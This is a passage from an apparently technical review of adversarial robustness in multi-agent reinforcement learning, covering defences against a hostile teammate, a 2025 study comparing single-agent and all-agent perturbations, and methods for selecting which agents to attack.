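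The earlier example shows what the update adds. Suppose only the first teammate can be hostile, with probability 0.1. Relying on both teammates then earns 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 8.05 on average, more than the 5 from working alone. An agent that uses only the initial probability therefore always relies on them, and earns −0.5 whenever the teammate is hostile. Now suppose the agent sees the teammate walk away, which a loyal teammate does with probability 0.05 and a hostile one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule the probability of hostility rises to

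(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

Relying on both teammates would now earn only about 4 on average, so the agent switches to working alone.

The Byzantine paper proves that both equilibria exist when the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, though the agents may have to randomise their actions, as in many zero-sum games. It also proves that the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst adversary, but only as time goes to infinity, when the agents' beliefs have converged on the true types. Beliefs may not converge in a StarCraft battle, because it is short and an adversary that behaves well until the decisive moment gives its teammates little evidence of its type.

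To apply Bayes' rule exactly, the agents would need to know one another's policies, which they do not when deployed. The researchers therefore train a neural network to estimate the types from an agent's history, using the true types as labels. The adversary learns faster than the team, so the team always trains against something close to the most harmful response to its current policy. This training converges under certain assumptions, but the researchers leave open how to guarantee a global solution from a finite amount of training without restrictive assumptions.

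### How the defences fared when one agent turned hostile

The experiments used a small matrix game from Han, Su and colleagues, a foraging task for four agents, and a StarCraft battle in which four marines face three. When one marine is hostile, three loyal marines remain, so the team still matches the enemy in number. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds and then trained a separate adversary against each agent, which gave 20 attacks in the StarCraft battle. Under the earlier classification, the averages are mean-victim scores, not worst-victim scores.

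The comparison included MADDPG, M3DDPG, plain MAPPO, RMAAC (the training method of He and colleagues) and EAR-MAPPO, which seeks the *ex ante* equilibrium and is otherwise the same as EIR-MAPPO without the beliefs. Another version of EIR-MAPPO received the true types, which shows how well a team could do without having to infer them.

With a hostile agent in the team, EIR-MAPPO came close to the maximum reward in each environment (20 in StarCraft) and matched the version given the true types. Without an attack, it did about as well as MAPPO. The researchers also tried random actions, false observations and adversaries trained against other methods. Averaged over all these disturbances, EIR-MAPPO beat the baselines by 5.81 per cent in the matrix game, 5.88 per cent in foraging and 25.45 per cent in StarCraft. The much larger gain in StarCraft suggests that inferring types matters more in some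 tasks than in others.

The marines' behaviour suggests where some of the methods went wrong. Under MADDPG and M3DDPG, a hostile marine could easily mislead its teammates, as in the battle described earlier. EAR-MAPPO's marines sometimes kited successfully but spread their fire over two enemies. In one battle, two weakened marines retreated when the hostile marine advanced, as though it were coming to help, and left another weakened marine exposed. EIR-MAPPO's marines kited and concentrated their fire.

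### Why M3DDPG lost

Li and colleagues (2025) write that M3DDPG agents trained against small perturbations of all agents "fail when exposed to large uncertainties applied to individual agents". They cite the 2019 paper, which contains no such experiment, and M3DDPG is not one of the three algorithms they trained to compare the two scopes. The closest evidence is in the Byzantine paper, which shows the scores of M3DDPG and the other methods when one agent is taken over, but only as bar charts. M3DDPG clearly does worse than EIR-MAPPO there, but the two methods differ in several ways at once.

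| Methods compared under a one-agent takeover | Difference in training | Behaviour in StarCraft |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG and M3DDPG | M3DDPG adds small perturbations of the other agents | A hostile marine easily sways both teams |
| MAPPO and EAR-MAPPO | EAR-MAPPO adds a possible complete takeover | MAPPO neither kites nor concentrates fire; EAR-MAPPO sometimes kites |
| EAR-MAPPO and EIR-MAPPO | EIR-MAPPO adds beliefs about who is hostile | Only EIR-MAPPO both kites and concentrates fire |
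| M3DDPG and EIR-MAPPO | Base algorithm, scope, magnitude and beliefs all differ | EIR-MAPPO withstands the takeover much better |

The researchers could not build M3DDPG on top of MAPPO, because M3DDPG needs a critic that takes actions as inputs and MAPPO's critic takes only the state. The choice of algorithm therefore accounts for an unknown part of the gap. M3DDPG's gradient step also assumes continuous actions, while StarCraft units choose from a fixed list, so the researchers tested M3DDPG outside the setting Li, Wu and colleagues designed it for.

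MADDPG is a more direct comparison for M3DDPG because the two share a base algorithm. Both teams were easily swayed, which suggests that training against small perturbations gave little protection against a takeover. The result does not suggest that this training caused the weakness, since MADDPG had it too.

Scope is the least convincing explanation for the failure. As shown earlier, the all-agent test is at least as hard as the single-agent one when the budgets are equal. Here they were far from equal, because M3DDPG's training moved actions by at most about 0.1, while the test replaced one agent's actions altogether. The magnitude of the perturbation is a more plausible cause, and Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledged this limit. But a takeover also lasts for the whole episode and follows a learned plan, whereas the perturbations in M3DDPG's training respond only to the critic's local gradient.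 The Byzantine experiments cannot separate the effect of magnitude from the effect of this stronger adversary.

A direct test would train four versions of MADDPG, applying small or large perturbations to either one or all of the other agents. If the version trained with small perturbations of one teammate did as badly under a takeover as M3DDPG, scope would not explain M3DDPG's poor performance. If the version trained with large perturbations of one teammate did well and the version trained with large perturbations of all of them did badly, scope would matter, perhaps because the latter team had learned not to cooperate.

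RMAAC provides some evidence that defences can transfer between scopes. The game defined by He et al. gives every agent an adversary, yet the Byzantine paper reports that RMAAC withstands false observations given to a single agent. That test used budgets of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the largest of which can shift a feature by half its range if the range is −1 to 1. RMAAC failed when an adversary controlled one agent's actions instead. If RMAAC was trained for these tests with an adversary for every agent, its defence carried over from all agents to one, but only against perturbed observations.

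### EIR-MAPPO and false observations

Published accounts disagree on whether EIR-MAPPO withstands observation perturbations. In 2025, Li and colleagues cited it as a method that remains vulnerable to them after training against perturbed actions. But the paper they cite, which has the same first author, reports that EIR-MAPPO stayed robust under false observations in tests, although it had not been trained on them. The 2025 claim, like the one about M3DDPG, is supported only by the citation.

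The tests in the Byzantine paper falsified the observations of one agent at a time. False observations can do harm only by changing that agent's actions, and an adversary that controls those actions directly, with the same information, can do at least as much damage. A team that has learned to withstand the worst takeover of any one agent should therefore also withstand false observations given to one agent.

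The argument no longer applies when every agent receives a false observation. EIR-MAPPO trains with at most one hostile agent, and its loyal agents judge their teammates from their own observations. If all these observations are slightly wrong, each agent may act badly and also misjudge the others. The researchers say their method extends straightforwardly to adversaries that control several agents, but they did not test this. EIR-MAPPO may thus be vulnerable when every agent's observations are perturbed. This would reconcile the two accounts, though neither offers this explanation.

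## The 2025 study that tested both scopes

Comparing M3DDPG with EIR-MAPPO could not isolate the effect of scope, because the two methods differ in too many other ways. A more informative approach is to put the same trained teams through both tests and see whether the teams that do well in one also do well in the other. Li and colleagues did this in an empirical study published in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They concluded that robustness does not carry over between scopes and advised testers to use both. The advice is sensible, but their statistics support the conclusion only weakly.

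### Teams, tasks and perturbations

Li and colleagues trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 simulated tasks in four environments. Six tasks use a pair of robot hands for actions such as pushing a block, turning a cup or stacking two blocks. Six use small quadrotors that fly in formation, avoid obstacles or swap places. Three involve traffic. One of these controls the signals at a 5-by-5 grid of intersections, and in the other two a line of vehicles must either catch up with a leader or slow down behind one. The last three tasks use the power grids with 6, 22 and 38 solar inverters.

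They also varied 15 hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or network size. Starting from a default, they changed one setting at a time. They mainly wanted to find settings that make teams more robust, but the variants also gave them a large collection of policies with different strengths and weaknesses, which is necessary for comparing scopes.

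They trained every variant with five random seeds, froze the policies and measured the reward under 27 conditions. One condition had no perturbation, thirteen covered performance during a perturbation, and thirteen covered recovery afterwards. Twelve of the thirteen perturbation types come in pairs that differ in scope.

| What the test perturbs | Rules for choosing the perturbation | All agents | One agent |
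|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise, greedy, learned | ε = 0.1 each | ε = 0.2 |
| Actions | Random, greedy, learned | ε = 0.1 each | ε = 0.2, or full control for the learned attack |
| Environment | Worst of 50 sampled episodes | Affects everyone | – |

The environment perturbations change quantities such as obstacle size or electricity demand. They have no single-agent version, so they are not part of the comparison of scopes.

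Li and colleagues count 5 seeds × 27 conditions × 18 tasks × 34 hyperparameter variants = 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 GPU hours. Each experiment tests one policy in one condition, so this count implies 3,060 trained policies. The true number is unclear because the product has no factor for algorithms, although Li and colleagues' conference slides list three algorithms next to the same product. The hyperparameter options in the paper also give 29 variants (the default and 28 alternatives), not 34, and only 22 to 24 of them apply to any one algorithm. These discrepancies do not affect the direction of any result, but they leave open how many policies each correlation is based on.

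### Performance during a perturbation and after it

Li and colleagues separate robustness from resilience, two words that much of the field uses interchangeably. For a fixed policy π they define

J_robust(π) = E_u E_{s_0 ∼ ρ_0} E_{π,u}[Σ_{t ≥ 0} γ^t r_t]

J_resilience(π) = E_u E_{s_u ∼ ρ_u} E_π[Σ_{t ≥ t_u} γ^t r_t]

Here u is a perturbation and r_t is the team's reward at step t. For robustness, the team starts from an ordinary state, drawn from ρ_0, and the perturbation acts while the team earns its reward. For resilience, the team starts at time t_u from a state the perturbation has produced, drawn from ρ_u, and faces no further disturbance. In a power grid, robustness is how well the grid keeps the voltage steady despite faulty sensors, and resilience is how well it restores normal operation after the fault ends.

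Two cases with quadrotors show that a team can have either property without the other. In one, the team is resilient but not robust. Two quadrotors fly to separate goals while a greedy attack slightly falsifies both quadrotors' observations. They get close to their goals but keep drifting away because the false observations disrupt their fine control. Once the attack stops, they reach the goals without trouble.

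In the other case, two quadrotors share a goal in a space with obstacles. When the test makes the obstacles larger and more numerous, they still reach the goal with minor collisions. When they start a new episode from the state the perturbation left them in, they are already near the goal. One accelerates too fast and overshoots, and both then struggle to settle. This team is robust but not resilient. (The appendix has the two labels the other way round, but its descriptions of the flights fit the definitions as given here.)

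The overshooting quadrotors also show a problem with the resilience score. Each team starts its recovery from the state it reached under the perturbation, so a team that withstood the perturbation well may start closer to its goal than one that withstood it badly. The scores then reflect both how well the teams recover and how much they had to recover from. Starting all teams from the same set of disturbed states would separate these two effects.

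Scope also means something different for resilience than for robustness. While one agent is under attack, its teammates must cope with a malfunctioning member. After the attack, every policy works normally again, but the team must recover from an uneven state, such as one quadrotor far off course and the other on target. Perturbing all agents may instead leave each of them slightly out of place. A team could recover well from the uneven state even if it could not cope with the malfunctioning member, so the two scopes might give similar results for resilience and different results for robustness, or the reverse.

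### From rewards to correlations

A reward of 100 may be excellent in one task and poor in another. Before combining tasks, Li and colleagues therefore convert each reward R to a z-score,

R_norm = (R − μ_task) / σ_task

where μ_task and σ_task are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards in that task, across algorithms, hyperparameters and perturbations, and with untrained policies included. They then compute the Pearson correlation between every two perturbation types. If x_k and y_k are the scores of policy k under the two types, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the correlation is

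r = Σ_k (x_k − x̄)(y_k − ȳ) / √(Σ_k (x_k − x̄)² · Σ_k (y_k − ȳ)²)

It is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

The z-score puts the tasks on one scale but does not remove every difference between them. It subtracts the same mean from all scores in a task, whichever perturbation produced them. If the all-agent test is harder in some tasks and the single-agent test is harder in others, that difference remains and lowers the correlation between the tests. The made-up scores below show how large this effect can be.

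| Task | Policy | All-agent score | Single-agent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| A | 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 3 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The four scores in each task already average 0 and have the same spread in both tasks, so converting them to z-scores would not change the pattern. Within each task, the same policy does better in both tests, so either test would lead to the same choice of policy. Yet the correlation between the two tests over all four policies is −0.8.

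Pooling can also push correlations up. Some hyperparameter settings probably prevent a team from learning its task, and such a team does badly under every perturbation. A few of these failures would make the results for all thirteen perturbation types appear to agree. Li and colleagues report that changing a single hyperparameter could change robustness by as much as 1,123 per cent, relative to the gap between an untrained team and one trained with default settings. With so much variation from training alone, a high correlation between scopes might only show that both tests distinguish trained teams from untrained ones.

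To find out whether the tests rank policies differently, one would have to calculate the correlation within each task, preferably leaving out the teams that never learned that task. The pooled correlation is harder to interpret because it mixes differences between policies with differences between tasks.

### The result for scope

Li and colleagues used an analysis of variance to compare the correlations. This test checks whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. Its statistic, F, is the variation between the group averages divided by the variation within the groups, each adjusted for the number of groups and data points. Here, each data point is the correlation for one pair of perturbation types.

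They report F(1,142) = 4.36 for the effect of scope on robustness and F(1,142) = 7.00 for its effect on resilience, both with p below 0.05. For modality (whether the test perturbs observations, actions or the environment), the values are F(2,153) = 9.53 for robustness and F(2,153) = 14.51 for resilience, both with p below 0.001. They take these results as evidence that robustness and resilience do not generalise across modalities or scopes.

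A small p-value does not show that an effect is large. The share of the variation that a grouping accounts for follows from the published figures:

share = df_1 · F / (df_1 · F + df_2)

where df_1 and df_2 are the two numbers in brackets after F. The last column below is calculated from this formula and does not appear in the paper.

| Grouping | Measure | F | Share of variation in the correlations |
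|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Robustness | 4.36 | 3.0% |
| Scope | Resilience | 7.00 | 4.7% |
| Modality | Robustness | 9.53 | 11.1% |
| Modality | Resilience | 14.51 | 15.9% |

Modality thus accounts for three to four times as much of the variation as scope does. About 95 to 97 per cent of the variation is among results with the same scope, so it must come from something else, such as modality, the attack rule or chance.

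The paper's heading for the scope result goes further and calls perturbations of individual agents and of all agents "uncorrelated". The test cannot establish this, because it detects only a difference between two average correlations, and both could be high. If correlations averaged 0.8 within a scope and 0.7 between scopes, the difference might well be significant, but a team's all-agent score would still predict about half the variance in its single-agent score. The text of the paper does not report either average, although the averages would be more informative than F.

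In the abstract, Li and colleagues warn that a team able to cope with noise in every agent's actions might still fail when noise affects what one agent sees. This example, the best-known version of the claim, is also hard to interpret because it changes both the modality and the scope. Modality has the larger effect, so it could account for such a failure by itself. An example about scope would keep the modality fixed, such as a team that withstands action noise on every agent but fails under action noise on one.

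### Which correlations the test compares

Li and colleagues do not define the groups in their analysis, and the definition matters. With two groups, 142 degrees of freedom correspond to 144 data points, the number of cells in a 12-by-12 table. Twelve perturbation types form only 66 distinct pairs, but a full table lists each pair twice and includes twelve correlations of a perturbation type with itself, which always equal 1.

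The claim about generalisation, read naturally, suggests that the analysis compared correlations within a scope to correlations between scopes. If it used the whole table, the twelve 1s on the diagonal would all fall into the within-scope group and raise its average. Even if scope made no difference, and the remaining correlations averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, the within-scope average would be 0.58 and F would be about 4.6. The reported F for robustness is 4.36, so the diagonal alone could produce a result of that size.

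The modality test, however, suggests a different arrangement. With three groups, 153 degrees of freedom correspond to 156 data points. That is the number of cells (13 × 12) in a 13-by-13 table without its diagonal, where each row holds one perturbation type's correlations with the twelve others. Sorting the cells by row gives three modality groups, with 72 cells for observations, 72 for actions and 12 for the environment. Without the environment's row, 144 cells remain, 72 for each scope. This arrangement is likelier because one simple rule reproduces both pairs of published numbers, but it is still a reconstruction.

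If this is what Li and colleagues did, the diagonal is no longer a problem, but the test does not measure transfer between scopes. It compares how strongly single-agent and all-agent perturbations correlate with perturbations in general. Each correlation between a single-agent and an all-agent perturbation appears once in each group, so it adds equally to both averages and cannot make them differ.

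Two invented cases, which leave out correlations with the environment perturbation, show the consequence. In the first, correlations are 0.9 within each scope and 0 between them, so success under one scope gives no information about success under the other. The two groups still have equal averages, and the statistical test finds no difference. In the second, correlations are 0.9 among all-agent perturbations, 0.5 among single-agent perturbations and 0.7 between the scopes. The group averages are 0.79 and 0.61, and the statistical test may well find a significant difference, even though correlations are higher between the scopes than among single-agent perturbations.

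Both arrangements also count repeated values as new evidence. If the duplicates were removed and scope still explained the same share of the variation, F would fall to about 2 for robustness and a little over 3 for resilience, both below the roughly 4 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. The same correction would reduce the F values for modality to about 4.7 and 7.1, still above the threshold of roughly 3.1. The finding on modality is therefore much safer than the finding on scope.

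Even the distinct pairs are not independent, because all 66 correlations come from twelve sets of scores, and one unusual perturbation type affects eleven of the correlations. A test that accounts for this would shuffle the scope labels instead of the individual correlations. The twelve types form six matched pairs, each with the same modality and attack rule, and the labels can be swapped within any pair. That gives 64 labellings, but reversing all the labels at once leaves the division into "same scope" and "different scope" unchanged, so only 32 divisions are distinct. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/32, or about 0.03, so the result would barely be significant even if the real labels gave the most extreme value.

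Resampling the 18 tasks is another option, and would be more useful because it would help show whether the result would hold for a new set of tasks.

### Scope or severity

A separate problem, which no statistical test can fix, is that the single-agent budget is twice the all-agent one, so scope and magnitude change together, as in the constructed example. The gap may be wider for the learned attack on actions. The main text gives a budget of 0.2 for every single-agent action perturbation, but according to the appendix the learned attack takes over its victim with probability 1, which is ten times the per-agent budget in the all-agent version.

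Li and colleagues also measured how strongly the reward without perturbation predicts the reward under each perturbation type. The more reward a perturbation took away, the weaker the prediction. This relationship was strong for both robustness (r = 0.85) and resilience (r = 0.76), and it also appeared when they analyzed single-agent and all-agent perturbations separately.

It can also produce a difference between scopes where scope has no effect of its own. Suppose that every score reflects only a team's general quality plus independent noise. Let a be the correlation of any single-agent score with quality, and b the correlation of any all-agent score with quality. Two single-agent scores then correlate at a², two all-agent scores at b², and one of each at ab. The average within scopes exceeds the correlation between scopes by

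(a² + b²)/2 − ab = (a − b)²/2

which is positive whenever a and b differ. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the average within scopes is 0.53 and the correlation between them 0.45. A reader who saw only these two numbers might conclude that robustness fails to transfer between scopes, when one set of tests was simply harsher than the other. If the analysis grouped the correlations by row, a difference in severity would show up even more directly, since the harsher set would correlate less with nearly everything.

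Which test is harsher probably depends on team size. The summed budget mε is a rough guide, and the values below are again calculated from the paper's team sizes and budgets.

| Team | Agents | Summed budget, all-agent test | Relative to one agent at 0.2 | Relative to one agent under full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robot hands | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Smallest power grid | 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
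| Vehicles slowing down | 7 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Medium power grid | 22 | 2.2 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Traffic signals | 25 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Largest power grid | 38 | 3.8 | 19 | 3.8 |

The two tests have equal summed budgets with two agents, but with 38 agents the all-agent test has 19 times as much. For the learned action attack, the single-agent test has five times the all-agent test's summed budget in a team of two, but about a quarter of it in the largest grid. The z-scores do not correct for these differences, because the relative harshness of the two tests changes from task to task, as in the example with tasks A and B.

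A further doubt is that the all-agent test is very different in two-agent teams and in large ones. The six tasks with robot hands and the two quadrotor flights described above all have two agents, so such teams make up at least eight of the 18 tasks. If random actions affect each agent independently with ε = 0.1, exactly one of the two agents acts randomly at 18 per cent of the steps, and both do at only 1 per cent. The single-agent test disturbs its victim at 20 per cent of the steps. In both tests, therefore, one agent acts erratically about a fifth of the time, and the main difference is that the all-agent test changes which agent it is. In the largest power grid, the all-agent test disturbs at least one inverter at 98 per cent of the steps and nearly four inverters on average.

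Observation perturbations, by contrast, can affect both agents at every step. But in a team of two, perturbing all agents means perturbing only one more than in a single-agent attack. A result averaged over such teams and the large grids is weak evidence of what happens as more agents are perturbed.

In the appendix, Li and colleagues give a sample command for a single-agent observation attack on the cup-turning task that sets the budget to 0.1, while the main text states 0.2, which makes the budgets even less certain. The command may only illustrate how to use the software. If the reported runs did use 0.1, the observation tests compared the two scopes at equal ε, and would be better evidence about scope than tests run as the main text describes. But at equal ε the single-agent test is weaker by construction, as explained earlier, and the total budgets across the two hands would no longer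 match, at 0.1 for the single-agent attack and 0.2 for the attack on both.

The study also does not specify how the victim was chosen in the single-agent tests. The choice may not matter much in the traffic grid, where the agents have similar roles, but it could matter in a power grid, because an inverter's influence presumably depends on where it sits in the network. In such a task, a low correlation between the results for the two scopes might only mean that the victim had little influence.

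### The MADDPG teams and shared networks

The relation between severity and correlation was weak only for action perturbations (r = 0.37 for robustness, p = 0.19). Li and colleagues traced this to the MADDPG teams, which held up unusually well when a single agent's actions were perturbed. Without those teams, r rose to 0.69 for robustness and 0.91 for resilience.

Their explanation is that MADDPG explores by adding noise to the agents' actions until the end of training. MAPPO and HAPPO also act quite randomly at first, but their policies become more deterministic as they converge, so the agents have less recent experience of erratic actions.

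If the explanation is right, it counts against the study's general conclusion. MADDPG's exploration noise affects all the agents and is small, with a default scale of 0.1, yet the teams that trained with it coped well with a larger perturbation of one agent. Ordinary exploration noise alone would then have produced robustness that transferred from the all-agent scope to the single-agent scope. The explanation would also fit badly with the study's account of M3DDPG, which trains against similarly small perturbations.

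If exploration noise gives MADDPG teams their advantage when one agent's actions are perturbed, teams trained with very little noise should lose that advantage. Li and colleagues' experiments could be used to check this, since they trained MADDPG with five noise levels from 0.001 to 1. However, they report only that the overall effect of more noise depends on the task, and that very large noise can spoil a well-trained policy.

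The MADDPG teams may also have contributed to the scope result. When a group of policies scores very well in the single-agent action tests but has no matching advantage in the all-agent ones, the correlation between the two falls. Li and colleagues left MADDPG out when they re-examined severity, but they report no scope comparison without it. Repeating the comparison for each algorithm would show whether the difference holds for all three or comes from just one.

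Parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network, could affect the two tests differently. Agents with the same network and similar observations may err together, which hurts a team that relies on redundancy but helps one that needs every member. The single-agent test cannot reveal this effect because it leaves the other agents' observations correct.

Li and colleagues found that sharing a policy between agents reduced cooperation, robustness and resilience on average across their tasks (paired t-test, t(161) = 7.01, p < 0.001). They suggest that a shared policy is more vulnerable because it relies on the other agents following the same policy, which they no longer do once a perturbation affects them. However, sharing combined with other settings helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar observations and aims. They therefore recommend sharing for teams of similar agents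 and advise against it for teams with distinct roles.

Their figures combine all perturbation types, so they don't show whether parameter sharing does more harm at one scope than at the other. The degrees of freedom correspond to 162 pairs (18 tasks × 3 algorithms × 3 measures), but according to the appendix, HAPPO does not support parameter sharing, so it is unclear what the HAPPO pairs compare.

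The choice between shared and separate networks affects performance without perturbation. In extra runs with MAPPO on a StarCraft map with three marines on each side, separate networks reduced the average reward from 18.62 to 11.58. In HalfCheetah, where the agents control different joints of one body, separate networks raised it from about 19,300 to 28,300. A comparison of scopes that uses shared networks in some tasks and separate ones in others could also reflect this difference.

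### Why test both scopes, and how to compare them

Li and colleagues recommend that testers evaluate observation, action and environment perturbations separately, and that they perturb both individual agents and whole teams. The second recommendation does not depend on a significant F-statistic, because a broken motor and a calibration error common to all sensors are both realistic faults. A designer who expects both should test for both, even if the scores usually agree. For random and greedy perturbations, testing the second scope takes little extra work once the teams are trained. Learned attacks take more, because testers must train a separate adversary for each scope.

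The stronger claim, that success at one scope is a poor predictor of success at the other, needs a different analysis. Li and colleagues say that they have released their code and results. If these include the scores of individual policies, much of the analysis would require no new training. For each task, one could take two tests with the same modality and attack rule but different scopes, such as Gaussian noise on all agents' observations and on one agent's, rank the policies by each test, and calculate how well the rankings agree. Six such pairs in 18 tasks would give 108 comparisons, each within a single task and modality.

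Even two runs of the same test rank policies somewhat differently, because episodes vary and a learned adversary may train better in one run than in another. The correlation between scopes should therefore be compared with the correlation between repeated runs at one scope. If repeated all-agent tests correlate at 0.95, a correlation of 0.65 between scopes would suggest that the tests measure different things, but if they correlate at only 0.7, little of the disagreement would be due to scope.

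The study's early-stopping procedure offers a more practical measure. Li and colleagues save each policy at several points in training and keep the version with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience, which improved robustness by 13.62 per cent on average. They choose and score the versions on the same perturbations, so part of the gain may be luck. One could instead choose a version by its all-agent scores alone, then compare its reward under single-agent perturbations with that of a version chosen by single-agent scores on separate episodes. The difference would directly measure the reward lost by testing only one scope. Separating the effect of the number of perturbed agents from that of the size of the perturbation would still require new tests that vary m and ε independently.

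## Choosing which agents to perturb

Single-agent and all-agent tests, the two usual scopes, cover only eleven of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of a ten-agent team. To test the subsets in between, a tester has to decide which agents to perturb as well as how many, and the choice of agents can matter more than the perturbation budget. In one simulated battle with 144 agents, perturbing a well-chosen half of the team at ε = 0.3 did more harm than perturbing a random half at ε = 0.7.

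Testing agents one at a time and combining the worst of them does not reliably find the most damaging group to attack. Suppose three agents share six jobs worth one point each, and a job fails if an adversary controls anyone working on it. Agent A works on jobs 1 to 4, B on jobs 1, 2 and 5, and C on jobs 3, 4 and 6. The team loses four points if the adversary controls A, the most for any single agent. But it loses all six if the adversary controls B and C, compared with five for either pair that includes A. When agents are redundant, single-agent tests can even miss a dangerous pair entirely, as under policy R in the constructed example.

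### Selection in small teams

Lin and colleagues fixed their victim in advance. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, proposed what they believed was the first strategy for selecting victims. Their attack, c-MBA, uses a neural network f that learns from recorded play to predict the next state from the current state and the joint action. The attack falsifies observations so as to bring the predicted next state as close as possible to a chosen failure state, for example one in which a running robot has no forward speed. With victim selection, the problem at each time step is to

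minimise d(f(s_t, a_t), s_fail), where a_i = π_i(o_i + w_i·δ_i), w_i ∈ {0, 1} and Σ_i w_i = m

Here d is a distance, and w_i = 1 marks agent i as a victim. Gradient methods cannot handle such on-off choices, so Pham and colleagues instead use a second network to produce weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. They adjust the weights and the perturbations together, then attack only the m agents with the largest weights. During the search each agent receives only a fraction of its perturbation, but the final attack applies the victims' perturbations in full. Recomputing the perturbations once the victims were known worked as well as keeping the original ones, or better.

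In HalfCheetah 6x1, a running robot controlled by six agents, the drop in the team's reward at ε = 0.05 was 80 per cent larger with selected victims than with random ones, and 33 per cent larger than with fixed ones. In most of the tests, attacking random victims did less harm than attacking the best fixed victims. This is unsurprising, since a random choice averages over the agents and the best fixed choice is the most harmful of them in hindsight. In a version of the robot with only two agents, selecting victims was about as effective as choosing them at random. The paper also reports a gain of 267 per cent over random victims for a four-legged robot, but elsewhere it gives the same figure for the gain from recomputing the perturbations, so the HalfCheetah result is safer to rely on.

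Pham and colleagues also tried every subset at each step and attacked the one predicted to bring the next state closest to failure. This exhaustive search should solve the one-step problem at least as well as the weights do, but the weights led to a 35 per cent larger loss of reward. Closeness to the failure state after one step is evidently an imperfect guide to harm over an episode, and the weights' advantage probably does not come from solving the one-step problem better.

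Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for the victims and their worst actions together. Their method, RTCA, uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by recombination. Each candidate lists m agents and an action for each. Starting from 400 random candidates, the method repeatedly picks three of them and forms

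D_new = D_1 + 0.5·(D_2 − D_3)

The search mixes parts of the new candidate D_new into an existing one and keeps the result if it lowers the estimated value of the team's joint action. Zhou and Liu estimate this value with a new network trained on play that includes random actions, because the team's own value network estimates values as if every agent chooses well. They then use a single gradient step to change each victim's observation, by at most 0.1 per feature, to induce the chosen action.

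RTCA repeats the search at every time step. With so few agents, an exact search would often have been possible. On the StarCraft map 8m, where eight marines fight eight enemy marines, an agent has at most 14 actions: four moves, stopping, doing nothing and attacking any of the eight enemies. With one victim, there are 8 × 14 = 112 combinations of agent and action, fewer than the 400 candidates in the search's initial population. With two victims, there are 5,488 combinations.

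Zhou and Liu attacked teams trained with QMIX and with VDN, a related algorithm that adds up the agents' values. The rival attacks switched victims at random. On a map with three Stalkers and five Zealots, RTCA with one victim cut the QMIX team's win rate to 32 per cent, against 65 per cent under the strongest rival. For the VDN team, the figures were 6 and 42 per cent. RTCA's advantage was less consistent elsewhere, and it produced the lowest reward in 8 of the 14 combinations of map, team and number of victims. With 32 episodes per test, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

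On 8m with one victim, one of the random-victim attacks harmed the QMIX team more than RTCA did. This fits Zhou and Liu's view that selection matters less when all agents have the same role. But their comparison does not isolate selection, because RTCA also chooses the victim's action differently from the other attacks. One of those, for instance, is designed only to move the victim away from its usual action, whether or not that hurts the team. Running RTCA's action search on randomly chosen victims would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of agent.

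### A two-level problem

Large teams have too many subsets of agents to try them all. There are about 6 × 10^139 ways to choose 100 agents out of 1,000. Choosing 8 out of 64 gives 4.4 billion subsets, and in the vulnerable-agent paper by Li and colleagues (ICML 2026), one run with eight attackers took about 1.4 hours. At that rate, training an adversary for every subset would take about 700,000 years on one machine.

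Li and colleagues divide the attack into two levels:

min over K ⊆ {1, …, N} with |K| = k of [ min over π_adv of J(π_adv, π) ]

The outer minimisation picks a set K of k victims, which stays fixed for the whole episode. The inner minimisation trains the victims' most harmful joint behaviour while their teammates' policies π stay fixed. The two levels depend on each other because judging how harmful a set is requires knowing what a good adversary would do with it.

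Li and colleagues prove that the outer problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the team. The proof starts from the maximum coverage problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Given a collection of sets, the task is to pick k of them that together contain as many different elements as possible. Li and colleagues turn each set into an agent, and let an attack on that agent disable every element in its set. If U contains all the elements and S_i is the set for agent i, the team's reward is

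|U| − |∪_{i∈K} S_i|

so the k most harmful victims are exactly the k sets with the greatest coverage. A fast method for finding the worst victims in any team would therefore solve maximum coverage too. The example with A, B and C is a case of this kind. What makes it difficult is the overlap between the agents' jobs, because the harm from adding a victim depends on which victims the adversary already has. If the harms simply added up, one could rank the agents and take the top k.

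### Estimating the harm without training an adversary

To avoid the inner minimisation, Li and colleagues learn a value function V_i(s_i, μ, ε_i, ξ). It predicts agent i's value from its own state s_i, the distribution μ of all agents over states, its own budget ε_i and the team's average budget

ξ = (1/N)·Σ_j ε_j

They train it on 100 episodes of ordinary play so that, on average,

V_i(s_i, μ, ε_i, ξ) = r + γ·V_i(s_i′, μ′, ε_i, ξ) − (ε_i + ξ + ε_i·ξ)·‖Q_i‖

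where s_i′ and μ′ describe the next step and Q_i contains the values of actions in the undisturbed team. Without the last term this would be the usual equation for expected reward. The last term is a penalty for the attack, with one part for the agent's own perturbation, one for its teammates' and one for the combination. At ξ = 0.1, the factor in front of ‖Q_i‖ is 1.2 for an agent under full control and 0.1 for an untouched one.

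The penalty comes from the Fenchel–Rockafellar transform, a result in convex optimisation that can replace a search over a bounded set with a formula. If a perturbation changes a value linearly, the worst perturbation of size ε lowers that value by ε times a norm of the coefficients. Learning V_i takes about an hour, and the same V_i can be used for every subset of agents.

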